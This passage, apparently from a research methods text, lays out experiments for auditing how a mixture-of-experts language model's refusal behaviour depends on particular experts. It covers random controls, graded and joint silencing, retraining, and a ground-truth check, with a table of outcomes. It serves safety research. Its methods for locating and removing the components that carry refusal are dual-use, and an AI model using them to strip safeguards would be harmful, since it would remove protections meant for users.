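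Each comparison needs random controls. The experimenter might randomly draw 99 sets of experts that match the suspected set in size, layers, frequency of use and typical weight, and silence each in the same way. If the suspected set had no special role, silencing it would have only a 1% chance of doing more harm than silencing any of the 99 controls. Running all four versions on all 100 sets would take 400 tests, or just under three days on one machine if each test took ten minutes.

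Graded removal means reducing an expert's output in steps instead of all at once. *Attribution-Guided and Coverage-Maximized Pruning for Structural MoE Compression* (2026) found that nearly 40% of the internal channels in some experts carried negligible information, while other experts had far fewer such channels. Two experts could therefore cause the same loss when removed completely but differ greatly in how much partial damage they tolerate, and graded removal could reveal that difference. Experimenters should measure the margin between refusing and answering at each step, for the reasons that came up in the dose experiments on single neurons.

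For joint removal, the experimenter silences the suspected experts alone, their suspected substitutes alone, and then both groups together. As in the second-lesion test, the experimenter should also silence the suspected experts together with random groups that match the substitutes. The experimenter should report all of these refusal rates, because a single score per expert would hide the difference between the two invented cases.

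Measuring general ability requires tests with written answers, because a model can keep high multiple-choice scores while losing the ability to write a solution. Researchers should also ask the damaged model to classify requests as harmful or harmless, and to answer some harmless ones so that the judge can count needless refusals.

The last stage is to retrain the model with the experts still silenced. One copy of the damaged model trains on ordinary text, including replies to harmless requests, and another trains on the same amount of material with examples of refusal added. Intact copies should receive the same training, since it might change refusal in them too. Forcing the retrained model to use its earlier routes, as in the experiment with RASA, can help show whether training repaired the experts or changed the routing to avoid them.

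The possible outcomes bear on different meanings of vulnerability.

| Outcome | Likely interpretation | Meaning of vulnerability it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal falls under the same kind of removal that a real failure would cause | Users of the damaged model would see this loss | Surviving refusal |
| Zeroing costs more than masking, even with the mass matched | Replacement experts preserve some refusal, so masking understates what the missing experts did | Contribution |
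| Matching the mass removes most of the loss | Refusal depended on the strength of the combined signal more than on what those experts supplied | Contribution |
| Random sets cost about as much as the suspected set | The suspected experts have no special role | Contribution, though surviving refusal is still low |
| Refusal holds up under partial weakening and fails near complete removal | The model has some spare margin or capacity | Surviving refusal after partial damage |
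| Single removals cost little and the joint removal costs a lot | The groups may be able to replace each other, if the margins rule out a ceiling effect | Worst-case loss, as a lower bound |
| Written answers deteriorate along with refusal | Much of the loss may be general damage | Contribution, which the loss probably overstates |
| Refusal returns after training on ordinary text | The missing experts were probably permissive | Contribution, and surviving refusal after repair |
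| Refusal returns only with examples of refusal | Training may have taught the model to refuse in a new way | Surviving refusal after repair |

Retraining may leave refusal as high as before but make it depend on different experts. The lower bound on worst-case loss obtained before retraining would then no longer apply, and the experimenter would have to repeat the removals on the retrained model.

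The audit also needs a test with a known answer. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tests methods for studying brain lesions using simulated cases in which the researchers decided beforehand which one or two regions matter. For refusal, an experimenter could take an expert whose removal is known to reduce refusal and add an exact copy that runs only when the original is missing. The audit should then show no drop in refusal when only the original is removed, and the same drop as before the copy was added when both are removed. If it shows anything else, the procedure is faulty and its results for the model's real experts can't be trusted.
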